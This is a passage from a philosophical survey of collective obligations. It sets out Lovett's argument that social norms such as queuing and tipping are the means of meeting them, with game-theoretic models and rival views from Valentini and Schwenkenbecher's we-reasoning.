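# Social norms as a means of meeting collective obligations

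## What collective obligations are, and why people deliberating alone fail to meet them

A collective obligation is a duty that several people have together and that none of them has, or could meet, alone. Averting dangerous climate change is the usual example. No individual can do it, but many philosophers hold that humanity, or some large part of it, ought to. Lovett (2025) adds more everyday examples in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, such as making sure that people earn enough for their work and that children are well cared for. Moral philosophers ask who bears such duties and what each member owes as a result. There is also the practical question of how a crowd of people with their own interests and little knowledge of one another could meet them. Lovett's answer is social norms, which are informal shared rules such as queuing for buses or tipping waiters. Rival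 answers rely on people reasoning together as a group, or on organisations that can give orders and punish.

### The log and the water cart

A stranger lies under a log that takes five people to lift, and exactly five people are nearby. None of the five has a duty to lift the log, because none of them can lift it alone. Yet if all five walk on, something has gone wrong that their individual failings don't fully explain. Lovett argues that the five have the duty together. As a rough test, Lovett proposes that a collective obligation arises when a goal is morally very serious and people must coordinate to reach it, meaning that they must respond to and rely on what the others do. If each passer-by could easily lift the log, each would have an individual duty to lift it. Lovett admits having no general account of how serious a goal must be. Relieving a neighbourhood's boredom is not serious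 enough, so neighbours who set up a community radio station for that purpose cannot oblige everyone else to take a turn broadcasting.

The other standard case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will supply all the men equally. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose that a hundred altruists have already poured, so that each man will drink a tenth of a pint, and that no man could notice the effect of a further thousandth. Each of the other nine hundred can now reason that their own pint will do nobody any detectable good. If all nine hundred act on this reasoning, each man gets a tenth of a pint instead of a whole pint.

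Lifting the log takes all five people, so a single refusal defeats the rescue, and the other four see who refused. At the cart, one person's refusal makes no perceptible difference to anyone. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, draws a related distinction between strict joint necessity, where there are exactly as many people available as the task needs, and wide joint necessity, where there are more than enough. Most large collective tasks can succeed even if a few people don't contribute. For example, a population can be safe from an infectious disease with perhaps 90 per cent of its members immune, so any one family can skip the vaccine without bringing the disease back.

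A single pint may ease the men's thirst even if none of them can notice the difference. Suppose instead that a man's pain cannot ease unless he could notice the change. Then no pint from the hundred-and-first to the thousandth eases anything, so a whole pint relieves a man's thirst no better than a tenth of one. That is absurd, and Parfit concludes that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. In 1984 he still appealed to what the altruists do together to explain why each should pour, but he withdrew that appeal in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). There he argues that each pint gives a thousand men a drop more, which is reason enough to add it unless the cart is already full and the water would only spill. If the later Parfit is right, the duty to pour is an ordinary individual duty, and the cart is a weaker example of a collective obligation than the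 log. It is still a very good example of how tempting it is to discount a benefit that nobody will perceive.

### Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Companies and states have procedures for making decisions, and few philosophers object to saying that they have duties. Groups such as passers-by and carbon emitters have no such procedures. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that large groups of this sort cannot have obligations, because they cannot make decisions and only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.

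To support the first premise, Collins considers a case in which every human being decides to help halt climate change. Even then, humanity has not decided, because each person kept the final say over their own decision and nothing at the level of humanity controlled the result. The second premise rests on the purpose of obligations, which is to guide action. This is why people address demands to adults and corporations but not to volcanoes. Collins imagines God or aliens ordering humanity, through a giant loudspeaker, to halt climate change. No single listener could act on that order as it stands, since it far exceeds what any listener can do. Collins accepts that humanity is probably *able* to halt climate change, but argues that the duties fall on individuals and derive from the harm that needs to stop.

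Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, defends the opposite view, and holds that even the occupants of an office or the inhabitants of a village can have duties as a group. Wringe argues that sometimes the only way to explain why each member has the duty they have is to point to a duty of the group, and that talk of the group's duty then cannot be mere shorthand for talk of the members' duties. Wringe does grant that no two possible worlds differ in their collective obligations without also differing in some individual ones.

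Schwenkenbecher takes a middle position: people can hold a duty jointly, much as two musicians jointly play a duet, without a separate entity called "the group" that holds it for them. Suppose three people stand by a heavy table. Two can lift it, but three cannot, because of where the lifters have to stand. It is false that each of the three ought to lift, and it is arbitrary to pick out two of them as the ones who ought to. So it seems that the three together have a duty to ensure that two of them lift and one keeps clear, and that each person's part derives from that shared duty. This example is a problem for accounts that begin from individual duties, but it does not refute Collins, who confines the argument to large groups and leaves small ones open.

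The parties also differ on what each member owes. Parfit's 1984 principle is that if people would do the most good by all acting in a certain way, each ought to act that way, provided each knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will too. Lovett holds that each owes a fair share, meaning a contribution that would meet the group's obligation if everyone made a similar one. Collins, in earlier work that Schwenkenbecher reports, held that each should take steps towards forming a group that can act. Schwenkenbecher objects to all accounts that stop at individual contributions. When a motorcyclist lies under a burning car that no single bystander can lift, such accounts imply that people have duties to help with a rescue that is nobody's duty.

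Much of this disagreement doesn't need to be settled to answer the practical question. All sides agree that individuals owe something towards an outcome that none of them can secure alone, and a reader who sides with Collins can take "collective obligation" as a name for these linked individual duties. One difference does matter in practice, because Parfit's principle applies only to people who believe that enough others will act. People who cannot tell what the others will do may therefore be unsure even whether they have a duty.

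### Two separate obstacles

Lovett gives two reasons why collective obligations are hard to meet. One is motivational. People who deliberate alone give too little weight to the shared goal compared with their own interests and attachments. They take more than their fair share for themselves, and then more for their friends and families. Nobody can correct the weights in other people's minds each time they make a choice, and Lovett expects only limited results from persuasion. Tax is a familiar example of this problem. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points to free riders, who use public services that others pay for and pay nothing themselves, as proof that understanding what cooperation achieves is not enough to make everyone cooperate.

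The epistemic problem is that people cannot tell what others are doing, so they cannot tell what their own part requires. Lovett's example is fair distribution. Whether it is fair to give someone a certain good today depends on what they received on other occasions, and the giver knows nothing about most of those.

Ignorance of this kind can stop willing people from acting. In *How We Fail to Know*, Schwenkenbecher (2021) describes two friends who want to go to a concert together and agree that whichever of them learns the time and place will tell the other. One finds out and sends a message, which the other reads but forgets to answer. Both now know where to go, and each would go if the other did, but the sender has no reason to expect company and so doesn't decide to go. Bystanders at an emergency can fail to act for a similar reason. Each is alarmed, but sees the others standing still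 and infers that they see no cause for alarm. Schwenkenbecher also reports survey work by Geiger and Swim on students who accepted that the climate is changing. Those who wrongly believed that their fellow students disagreed were less willing to talk about it, and accurate information about the others' views made concerned students more willing. Talking is well short of making a sacrifice, but a false belief about other people was enough to keep some concerned students quiet.

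### A game with three players

With a public goods game, economists' standard model of such situations, we can separate the two problems exactly. Three people have 20 tokens each. Each person either keeps all 20 or contributes all 20 to a common pool, and each contribution gives every one of the three people 10 tokens. A contribution therefore turns 20 tokens into 30, but the contributor gets back only 10.

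| How many of the other two contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 20 |
| One | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 40 |

If all three contribute, each ends up with 30. If none does, each ends up with 20. A lone free rider gets 40, and a lone contributor gets 10.

In every row, keeping the endowment earns a player 10 more than contributing it, so a selfish player keeps it without needing to predict what the others will do. Three selfish players therefore finish with 20 each, although all of them would prefer 30. More information would solve the epistemic problem but leave the motivational one. Even if the players could see each other's tokens and knew exactly what the others intended, a selfish player who was certain that both others would contribute would still keep the endowment and collect 40.

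A conditional cooperator is someone who contributes if they expect enough others to contribute. Suppose such a player dislikes exploiting people who have done their part, so that keeping the endowment when both others contribute feels as bad as losing 15 tokens (any number above 10 gives the same pattern). When both others contribute, keeping is then worth 25 and contributing is worth 30, so the player contributes. When only one or neither of the others contributes, the player feels no such discomfort, and keeping is still better by 10.

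The player's choice now depends on what they expect the others to do. Let *p* be the player's estimate of the probability that both others will contribute. Contributing gains 5 with probability *p* and loses 10 with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile only if 5*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed two thirds. A player who regards the other two as independent of each other has to be about 82 per cent sure of each. Suppose three such players are each 75 per cent sure of each of the others. Each player then estimates the chance that both others will contribute at 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, so all three keep their tokens and end up with 20. All three were ready to contribute, so the motivational problem that arose among the selfish players was solved, but the epistemic problem alone produced the same bad result. The problem is worse in larger groups. If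 the player needed nine others all to contribute, with the same two-thirds threshold, they would have to be about 96 per cent sure of each.

Someone who cared equally about everybody's tokens would escape both problems in this game, because a contribution raises the group's total by 10 whatever the others do. This does not hold generally. In the log example, even a perfect altruist has to know whether four others will lift, because pushing alone achieves nothing and the time might be better spent calling an ambulance.

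Repetition often makes matters worse. Bicchieri notes that players in repeated games of this type start by cooperating, but that cooperation then declines steeply. On her account, they treat cooperation as a default rule and give it up when it proves costly. In the table, one free rider among three leaves the two contributors with 20 each, exactly what they would have had if nobody had contributed. A conditional cooperator who has seen this happen has good reason to expect less next time.

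### What a social norm is

In everyday terms, a social norm is a rule that members of a group generally treat as a standard for their own and each other's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out Bicchieri's more exact definition, which combines two expectations with a preference. A descriptive expectation (Bicchieri calls it "empirical") is a belief about how many others follow the rule. A normative expectation is a belief about how many others think people ought to follow it, and may include the belief that they will punish those who break it. People follow a social norm when they prefer to conform on condition that both expectations are high enough. How high they must be varies by person and by norm.

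Bicchieri describes laws as rules that the state sets out explicitly, specifying whom they cover and the penalties for breaking them. Norms usually have no author or date of origin, and people enforce them with praise, gossip, ridicule or exclusion. The same rule can be both a law and a norm. Running a red light can bring a fine, and most drivers would also think badly of someone who did it.

A habit can be as widespread as a norm without depending on what other people do. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, and nearly everyone would continue if they learned that their neighbours had stopped. Counting how many people do something therefore doesn't show whether a norm supports it.

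The same condition separates a norm from a private moral conviction. Bicchieri's test is to ask whether "the others did it too" is an acceptable excuse. It is a reasonable excuse for someone who has not paid their dues to a club where nobody pays, but no excuse at all for a soldier who has murdered prisoners. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a large band of thieves moves into a community with strict norms of honesty. People eventually stop expecting honesty from one another, find no reason to be honest themselves, and the norm disappears. A resident whose honesty was a private conviction would remain honest and be poorer as a result.

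Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's opinions, so they can be wrong. A norm in Bicchieri's sense can therefore persist even when everyone in the group privately dislikes it, because each member supposes that the rest approve and continues to comply. Schwenkenbecher cites work by Bicchieri and Mercier on female genital cutting, which suggests that private support for the practice is often much lower than its prevalence would lead people to assume. The reverse also happens, and matters more for collective obligations. Members of a group may privately think that everyone ought to contribute and still have no norm of contributing, because none of them expects the others to think so or to act on it.

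Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the game people are playing. A selfish player would otherwise do best by keeping the tokens whatever the others do. Under a norm, players do best by contributing if they expect the others to contribute and believe the others expect the same of them, much like the conditional cooperator with the 15-token discomfort. But the outcome where nobody contributes is also stable, because anyone who expects the others to keep their tokens does best to keep their own. So people may not follow a norm even when they know about it and approve of it.

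## The case that social norms are the way to meet collective obligations

A norm that people approve of but don't follow does nothing to meet a collective obligation, so anyone who recommends norms has to explain why people would follow them. Lovett's explanation is that human beings follow norms by nature, and Lovett's six-step argument depends heavily on this claim.

1. People have collective obligations.
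2. People who deliberate one by one meet these obligations badly, because of the motivational and epistemic problems.
3. Human beings adopt the norms of their group and follow them without much reflection, often against their own interests.
4. Setting up and maintaining good norms is therefore the most reliable means of meeting many collective obligations, and often the only one.
5. A group that has a duty to reach an end also has a duty to use the most reliable means to it. So the group ought to support good norms.
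6. Each member owes a fair share of what the group owes. Where a good norm exists, the fair share is to internalise it, which means taking it as one's own standard, keeping it, and criticising others who break it.

Lovett's argument is mainly meant to explain why social norms bind people morally at all, but it also explains how a crowd could do its duty in practice.

### Queuing in London and Rome

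When offices close in London, there are sometimes more people at a bus stop than the first bus can hold. They queue, and whoever arrived first boards first. In Rome people don't queue, and the quickest get on. Lovett holds that jumping the queue is wrong in London, but doubts that Romans do anything wrong by not queuing. The collective obligation here is to distribute public goods fairly, which for bus seats means that everyone should wait about equally long. A queue achieves this reasonably well, since those at the back will on average wait about as long as those at the front already have. Londoners therefore ought to keep their norm going, and each does a fair share by treating it as binding. Romans have no such norm to keep going, and one who queued alone would only miss the bus. They may have a duty to help establish a norm, but that is a less definite task.

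The queue also reduces how much anyone needs to know to be fair. A passenger only has to see who is standing in front, rather than find out how long each of the others has been waiting.

Lovett argues that people absorb norms rather than choose them, and first cites an experiment on three-year-olds by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello. The children saw an adult assemble a wooden bat and use it to push a block across a table into a gutter. The adult left without interacting with them. A hand puppet called Max then got the block into the gutter by lifting the table, and the children told Max off for doing it wrong. Lovett adds that people within one society mostly agree about queues and tips, whereas philosophers who think about ethics at length reach very different conclusions, so reflection is unlikely to be why people agree. Lovett adopts an evolutionary explanation from the anthropologist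 Joseph Henrich. Much of the knowledge that people depend on, such as how to make fire or cook cassava, is hard to put into words and is best learned by imitating people who are good at it.

This is good evidence that people pick up norms early and without deliberating, but weaker evidence that norms outweigh self-interest, because the children gave up nothing by correcting a puppet. Solving the motivational problem requires norms to outweigh self-interest, and for this claim Lovett relies on everyday observation, such as British people feeling terrible about jumping a queue even when they are about to miss a flight. Bicchieri's account, which makes compliance depend on expectations about others, suggests that the disposition to follow norms is more fragile.

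### What a norm does to a choice between two people

Two people fish the same lake. Each can be careful and throw back the young fish, or careless and keep them. If both are careful, the stock thrives. If only one is careless, that person also catches the young fish the other threw back. The table gives one fisher's payoffs.

| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 |
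| Careless | 9 | 3 |

Let *p* be the fisher's estimate of the chance that the other is careful. Let *k* be the guilt or other discomfort the fisher would feel from breaking a norm of care, measured in the same units as the payoffs. The expected payoff from care is 8*p*. The expected payoff from carelessness is 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) − *k*, or 3 + 6*p* − *k*. Care is therefore better only if *k* is greater than 3 − 2*p*.

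With no norm, *k* is zero and a fisher always does better by being careless, because 3 − 2*p* never falls below 1. Selfish players likewise always did better by keeping the tokens. A norm changes the result by adding *k* and raising *p*. A fisher with no trust needs an inner cost above 3 to be careful, while one with complete trust needs an inner cost above 1. When *k* is between 1 and 3, the fisher is careful only if trust is high enough. If *k* is 2, for example, *p* must exceed one half.

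Lovett claims that norms solve the epistemic problem by solving the motivational one, since people know how strongly others are disposed to follow norms and can therefore predict that they will comply. In the model, this could happen in a large community where people fish in pairs with strangers. Suppose 60 per cent of them have a *k* of 4, 30 per cent have a *k* of 2, and 10 per cent feel nothing. The 60 per cent are careful whatever they expect. Anyone who knows this can put *p* at 0.6 or more, which is enough to make those with a *k* of 2 careful too, so 90 per cent end up being careful. If only 40 per cent had a *k* of 4 and 30 per cent still had a *k* of 2, those with a *k* of 2 would be careful only if they expected one another to be careful.

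The calculation assumes that people who have internalised the norm feel guilty about breaking it whatever the other person does. If they feel guilty only when they exploit someone careful, as Bicchieri's conditional preferences would suggest, then *p* has to exceed 3/(2 + *k*). A fisher with a *k* of 2 now has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will be careful, rather than 50 per cent, and one with a *k* of 4, who previously needed no trust, has to be more than 50 per cent sure. Nobody is then careful regardless of what they expect from others, and general carelessness can persist even among people who would all feel guilty about exploiting one another. So Lovett's inference from motivation to prediction holds only if a good number of people follow the norm whatever others do.

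A small change to the payoffs makes inner cost unnecessary. Suppose young fish sell badly, so a careless fisher paired with a careful one gets 6 instead of 9. Carelessness now yields 3 + 3*p* in expectation and care still yields 8*p*, so trust alone is enough to make care the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.6. A norm would help build that trust, but so would a track record or a believable announcement. The case for norms in particular is strongest where people would be tempted to exploit even those they trust.

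### Whether norms are the most reliable means

The claim that norms are the most reliable means of meeting collective obligations requires comparing them with other means. Lovett compares them with persuasion, and norms are plausibly the more reliable of the two. But Lovett doesn't compare them with law or contract, the obvious alternatives.

A legal penalty, like guilt, can give people in the fishing example a reason to take care. If inspectors catch a careless fisher with probability *d* and the fine is *f*, a fisher does better by taking care when *d* × *f* is greater than 3 − 2*p*. If detection is certain, a fine slightly above 3 is enough even for someone who trusts nobody. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine for that person has to exceed 30, which is more than three times the most that anyone can earn from the lake. Guilt doesn't depend on inspectors, so a norm has the advantage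 where breaches are hard to detect. Law may well be more reliable where they are easy to detect and a court has authority over everyone involved, since a fine can deter even people who feel no guilt.

Lovett's own examples also suggest that other arrangements can meet the same obligations. The norm of tipping 20 per cent helps to ensure that New York waiters earn enough, but Tokyo has no tipping norm and restaurants there still have waiters. Lovett acknowledges a resemblance to Christopher Wellman's argument for a duty to obey the law. The last two steps of Lovett's argument would work just as well with "laws" in place of "norms" if laws were the more reliable means. In practice, laws and norms often work together, as with traffic rules and taxes.

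A less controversial principle is that people with a duty to reach an end also have a duty to use the best means. If five people can most reliably lift a log off a stranger by making a plan first, they ought to make a plan. Lovett allows that the principle may fail where the most reliable means is far more burdensome than one that is only slightly less reliable. This exception may matter more for norms than Lovett suggests, because people who uphold a norm have to criticise their neighbours as well as follow it themselves.

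### Bad norms and Lovett's test for a good one

The disposition that makes people queue also makes them follow norms that nobody should follow. Valentini gives the example of a slave society whose members publicly accept rules that are clearly not morally valid (*Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, 2024). If, as Lovett maintains, people adopt whatever norms surround them without much thought, they have little protection against learning cruel ones.

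Lovett's argument doesn't imply that people should obey such norms, because it covers only those that help to meet a collective obligation. But it does require a way to tell which norms help enough. Lovett considers setting a minimum level of success but rejects any such level as arbitrary. Lovett prefers to compare the present situation with what would happen if the norm disappeared, including whatever would probably replace it. On this test, people ought to uphold the norm if the goal would be less well served without it.

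Some norms that look pointless may have moral force. Diners at Oxford and Cambridge colleges stand while someone reads grace, and Lovett suggests that such rituals strengthen a group's bonds and make its members more willing to sacrifice for it. By contrast, Lovett doubts that the 100-millilitre limit on liquids in hand luggage makes passengers much safer, and thinks that completely pointless rules have no moral force.

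The test can be hard to apply. Whether a New York diner ought to tip depends on what would happen to waiters' pay if tipping died out. The diner can't easily know whether restaurants would raise wages, and norms were supposed to make this sort of knowledge unnecessary. The diner could simply follow the norm, but then nobody would be applying the test.

The norms of honour cultures raise a different problem for Lovett. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, describes them as requiring, or at least permitting, much violence in response to real or imagined insults. He also describes them as stable, and as deterring attacks and keeping cycles of revenge from escalating. Testini uses them to question David Owens's theory, but the problem extends to Lovett's. If a community would fall into unlimited feuding without its code of honour, the code serves the goal of saving lives better than its likely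 replacement would, and members seem to have a duty to uphold a norm that tells them to fight over insults. Lovett could reply that a stronger duty not to harm people overrides this one. Even so, a test that compares a norm with its *likely* replacement, and not with the best one people could establish, favours whatever norm is already entrenched.

### Fair shares, and what people owe when others default

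Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that a collective duty alone doesn't settle what each member owes. If ten guests together have a claim to a whole birthday cake, working out how much each may eat requires what Schulz calls a distributive scheme, such as equal slices, bigger slices for hungrier guests, or a lottery. Duties need such a scheme too. A student climate society may have a duty to organise a protest, but this leaves open whether Aisha, Betty or Carlos should apply for the permits.

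Lovett's fair share, which requires a similar sacrifice from everyone, is one such scheme, and it needs its own defence. It is also vague, because a similar sacrifice could mean contributing the same sum to a climate fund or the same proportion of income, and these would treat rich and poor very differently.

Norms make it easier, in one respect, to distribute a collective obligation. Everyone has the same duty to internalise the norm, and its content determines who does what. In Schulz's lifeboat example, each member of a trained crew takes up an established position, while a group of bystanders would first have to work out who should steer. But Schulz also observes that where roles already exist, people settled the question of distribution when they set up the roles. Under a tipping norm, diners pay part of a waiter's income directly, and one can still ask whether that is fair.

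The step from the group's duty to the member's also has critics. Lovett cites Dietz's *What We Together Ought to Do* as a source for it, but Dietz argues only that if people together have a reason to act, one of them may have a reason to do their part, and only if the others will do theirs. Dietz also argues that collective reasons to do good never affect what an individual ought to do, although other kinds of collective reasons can. *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons* (2019) calls the view that members always inherit their group's reason the "Simple Principle". It reports that Dietz finds the principle intuitively appealing but rejects it because of its implications. Lovett's fair-share step resembles the Simple Principle, with obligations in place of reasons. The disagreement matters a great deal where compliance is patchy, but less for a norm already in force, because most people are then doing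 their part and Dietz's condition holds.

Suppose that ten people have to supply 100 units of something, 10 each, and four give nothing. Lovett's formula refers to what would be enough if *everyone* contributed, so the other six still owe 10 each and the total comes to 60. Lovett takes this kind of view from Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, which argues that other people's failures do not increase what a person has to give. The alternative is for the six to make up the shortfall by giving nearly 17 units each. If 60 units would achieve nothing, Dietz's condition suggests that the six have no reason to contribute. Lovett might agree about that case, since the formula requires sacrifices to be "efficacious".

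Murphy's limit seems right when the stakes are low. In a passage Schulz quotes, Schwenkenbecher says that people may cut their contribution to a colleague's farewell present if others aren't paying their fair share, but that refusing an unfair share seems less permissible when someone's life depends on it. This is a particular problem for Lovett, whose theory covers only very serious goals and so applies mainly to cases where the limit is hardest to defend.

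Under a queuing norm, a person can't make up for someone else's queue-jumping by queuing twice. Those who still comply can only go on complying and criticise those who don't. If enough people default (Lovett doesn't say how many), the norm no longer exists and London has become like Rome. The duty to comply then gives way to a vaguer duty to help rebuild the norm.

### The campaigner who does not comply

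Monti, in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, raises a general doubt about arguments that appeal to a norm's value. People have a reason to support a valuable norm and to avoid destroying it. But a single breach rarely threatens a norm, so its value doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to comply on each occasion. Lovett answers that people owe it to the group to internalise the norm, not just to act in ways that happen to sustain it. Someone who has internalised the norm will comply, even (more contentiously) when nobody would ever find out.

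Lovett considers a case where breaking the tipping norm would serve its purpose better than following it. Waiters at an expensive restaurant may already earn plenty, so a diner might leave no tip there and tip more generously elsewhere. Lovett replies that the diner has a duty to help maintain the norm as well as to promote its goal, and that not tipping doesn't help maintain it.

This reply doesn't work in the case of someone who campaigns for tipping but never tips. Suppose the campaigner spends all their money on advertisements that remind people to tip, and works tirelessly to set up organisations that promote tipping. The campaigner may do more for the norm than any ordinary diner, and so appears to have contributed more than a fair share. Yet it still seems wrong for the campaigner to leave a restaurant without tipping.

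Lovett concedes that the fair-share theory cannot explain this, so he borrows an idea from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Kolodny holds that people wrong others by treating them as inferiors, partly by showing them less regard. Someone who always looks slovenly but criticises colleagues for coming to work in casual clothes claims a higher standing than they have. The campaigner does the same to other diners. Lovett doesn't think this idea could replace the fair-share theory, because most people who break norms are dissenters, not hypocrites. A diner who opposes tipping and doesn't ask anyone else to tip, for example, doesn't claim to be superior to anyone.

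Monti describes a similar character, a well-known artist in a neighbourhood where the norm is that everyone helps clean the park on the first Sunday of the month. The artist plays football instead, and makes up for it with art around the neighbourhood that everyone loves and that benefits people more than an extra cleaner would. Some neighbours still resent the artist's absence. Monti uses the case to argue against the theory that people owe compliance in return for benefits, which can't explain the resentment because the artist has more than repaid the neighbours. Lovett's theory explains it better. The art benefits the neighbourhood but does nothing to maintain the cleaning norm, so the artist hasn't contributed a fair share to the norm.

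Lovett plays down the campaigner, arguing that such cases are rare in real life. Extreme ones surely are. But politicians and managers promote rules as part of their job, and it is not unusual for them to break those rules. They have a duty to comply because hypocrisy is wrong, not because they must do their fair share. They could therefore escape the duty by no longer promoting the norm, which nobody who valued the norm would want.

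### Respect for agency as a rival explanation

Valentini explains the moral force of norms without appealing to collective obligations. On this account, a norm exists when enough people in a group publicly accept a rule, meaning that they believe people ought to follow it and firmly intend it to serve as a general standard. Valentini calls such intentions commitments. People have a duty to respect one another's commitments if these are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them isn't too burdensome, though weightier considerations can override this duty. Since norms express commitments, people have the same kind of duty to respect norms.

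As an Italian living in Britain, Valentini felt bound to queue for buses, and not because pushing in would have been unfair. It was out of respect for the way the British wanted things done. Another of Valentini's examples is a camper who borrows a neighbour's cooking pot without asking, washes it and puts it back before the neighbour returns. The camper has done no damage but has still wronged the neighbour, and Valentini thinks that only the moral force of property norms can explain why. (Lovett counts the borrowing as a harm, because it sets back the neighbour's interest in controlling their own things.)

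On Valentini's theory, the merits of a norm's content do little to explain why people should respect it, as long as the content is permissible. The theory therefore gives people a reason to respect existing norms, but no particular reason to create one where a collective obligation is going unmet, because there are not yet any commitments to respect. Lovett's theory gives people reasons to do both.

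Lovett objects that commitments alone do not create duties. If a Parisian, or even all of France, were committed to Londoners playing rock-paper-scissors for seats on the bus, Londoners would have no duty to play, not even those who don't care how people board. Someone might reply that they have a very slight duty, which almost anything outweighs. Lovett answers that norms would then create only slight duties too. But an English aunt who keeps commenting on her nephew's love life does something seriously wrong by the standards of English family life.

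Lovett also objects that people mostly acquire norms without reflection, so respecting those norms does little to honour anyone's exercise of reason. Valentini's account partly answers this objection, because it counts commitments as authentic if the people who hold them would not feel alienated from them on reflection. A commitment to a norm absorbed at the age of three could therefore count as authentic.

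Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, also doubts that commitments create duties. Suppose that a neighbour parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag and would like passers-by to stand to attention. Doing so would take little effort and the cause may be permissible, but Nieswandt sees no duty to do it. Nieswandt also finds the condition about cost almost empty. Standing for a national anthem is easy, but a pacifist may regard it as a serious sacrifice of principle, and the theory doesn't determine which measure of cost to use. Testini criticises the theory's account of what a commitment is. People normally intend only what they can control, and no individual controls whether a rule becomes a general standard, so Testini suggests that norms also depend on people's *desire* that it become one. Testini admits that this amendment changes little.

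Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions whether any single principle underlies norms as different as queuing, the offside rule in football and the duty to obey the law. This doubt also applies to Lovett, but less strongly, because Lovett accepts that people may have many kinds of reasons to follow norms and is looking for the one that covers the widest range of cases. Valentini answered Adams, Nieswandt and three other critics in *Response to My Critics* (2024).

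## The case for deliberating as a group instead

Lovett's case for norms starts from the claim that people who deliberate individually meet collective obligations badly. Several philosophers agree, but blame the question these people ask themselves. Someone who asks "What should I do?" has to treat everyone else's behaviour as a fact to predict. If the five people around the log each asked "What should we do?", the answer would be obvious, and so would each person's part in it. On this view, people can meet their collective obligations without a norm, provided they each ask what "we" should do.

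### How we-reasoning works

Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, calls this kind of deliberation we-reasoning, and adapts the idea from work by the game theorist Michael Bacharach and others. A person first frames the problem as one for the group, so the options include things that only several people together can do. The person then works out which joint pattern of action would be best, and does their part in it. One person can do this reasoning alone, without a meeting or a leader.

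The clearest illustration is a matching game, in which two people succeed only if they choose the same option. *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, by Blomberg and Petersson, describes two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, who reach a burning building from opposite sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. The neighbours cannot communicate, and they can rescue children only if they both go to the same room. The table shows how many children they save.

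| | Benny goes to the two children | Benny goes to the one child |
|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to the two children | 2 | 0 |
| Agnetha goes to the one child | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be Agnetha's estimate of the chance that Benny goes to the two children. If she goes there too, she can expect to save 2*p* children, and if she goes to the one child she can expect to save 1 − *p*. She should therefore go to the two if *p* is above one third. But Benny wants to go wherever Agnetha goes, so his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which is what she is trying to decide. This reasoning doesn't rule out both of them going to the one child, since neither could do better by switching alone. Caring more about the children wouldn't help, because the payoffs already assume that both neighbours want to save as many as possible. A we-reasoner compares the joint outcomes, sees that saving two children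 is best, and goes to the two.

One objection is that Agnetha could treat Benny's choice as a coin toss. Going to the two children would then save one child on average, and going to the one child would save half a child. Blomberg and Petersson reply that if this reasoning is rational for Agnetha, it is rational for Benny too. She knows that, so she can't keep assuming that he is equally likely to go either way. The reply succeeds against a theory of perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational. It doesn't show that real neighbours need we-reasoning to save the two children, since each has reason to go to them if they roughly guess that the chance of the other going there is above one third.

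The stag hunt is a harder test for individual reasoning. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, which is worth 2, or hunt a stag. The stag is worth 3 to each if both hunt it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A hunter who thinks there is an even chance that the other will hunt the stag expects 1.5 from hunting it, and so chooses the hare. Two hunters who reason as a group would hunt the stag and both be better off.

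### What people owe each other before they act

Schwenkenbecher applies this to moral duties. Two hikers find a third trapped under a fallen tree that takes two people to lift. If each of the two asks only "What should I do?", each concludes that they ought to help *if* the other helps. Both can then walk on without breaching this duty, because each had to help only if the other did.

The excuse is even easier to make when there are more helpers than the task needs. In Perth in 2014, dozens of commuters pushed a train sideways to free a man caught between it and the platform. Each could have reasoned that either enough others would push or too few would, so one more push was very unlikely to make the difference. Schwenkenbecher thinks many people in such situations start their reasoning from what the group can do.

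On this theory, people have a collective obligation when each of them ought to we-reason. Roughly, each must have reason to think that a joint option is morally best, to take it into account, and to work out their own part from it. They must also be able to carry it out together without undue burdens or conflicting with weightier duties. The relevant evidence is what a conscientious person would have, so people must look for evidence and also provide it to others, who need it for their own deliberation. For example, a willing hiker should show willingness at once and try to persuade a reluctant companion, instead of treating the reluctance as fixed.

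In *How We Fail to Know*, Schwenkenbecher develops this into a general duty to improve what other people know. Suppose it takes two passers-by to save a drowning child. A passer-by who sees the child can't excuse doing nothing by saying that the other didn't seem to have noticed. People may also hold such duties together, since some kinds of knowledge take many people to produce. One is what Schwenkenbecher calls public knowledge, which most people have and most people know to be widespread. Health campaigns can create it, and so can individuals who voice their worries. A group's ignorance excuses its inaction only if its members have met these duties.

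This adds to the debate the idea that people can be at fault for not knowing what others will do, and that they can often find out. Schwenkenbecher doesn't settle how much effort the duties require, and thinks nobody can write a general rule for it.

There is also no simple rule for when to we-reason. Schwenkenbecher imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button, who will free a trapped stranger if both press. Each should press despite knowing nothing about the other. We-reasoning should also be the default in everyday joint activities, such as helping someone lift a pram onto a bus. But Schwenkenbecher says people should sometimes we-reason unless they have reason to expect others to defect, and at other times only if they have reason to expect cooperation. Which policy applies matters a great deal when contributing is burdensome, and the theory leaves that to judgement.

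### An obligation on the group and perhaps on none of its members

Blomberg and Petersson think Schwenkenbecher ties collective obligation too closely to a duty to we-reason. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to enter the building. We-reasoning would then be pointless, so neither has a duty to do it. On Schwenkenbecher's account, they therefore have no collective obligation. Yet two children die whom they could have saved without significant risk, and it seems right to blame the pair.

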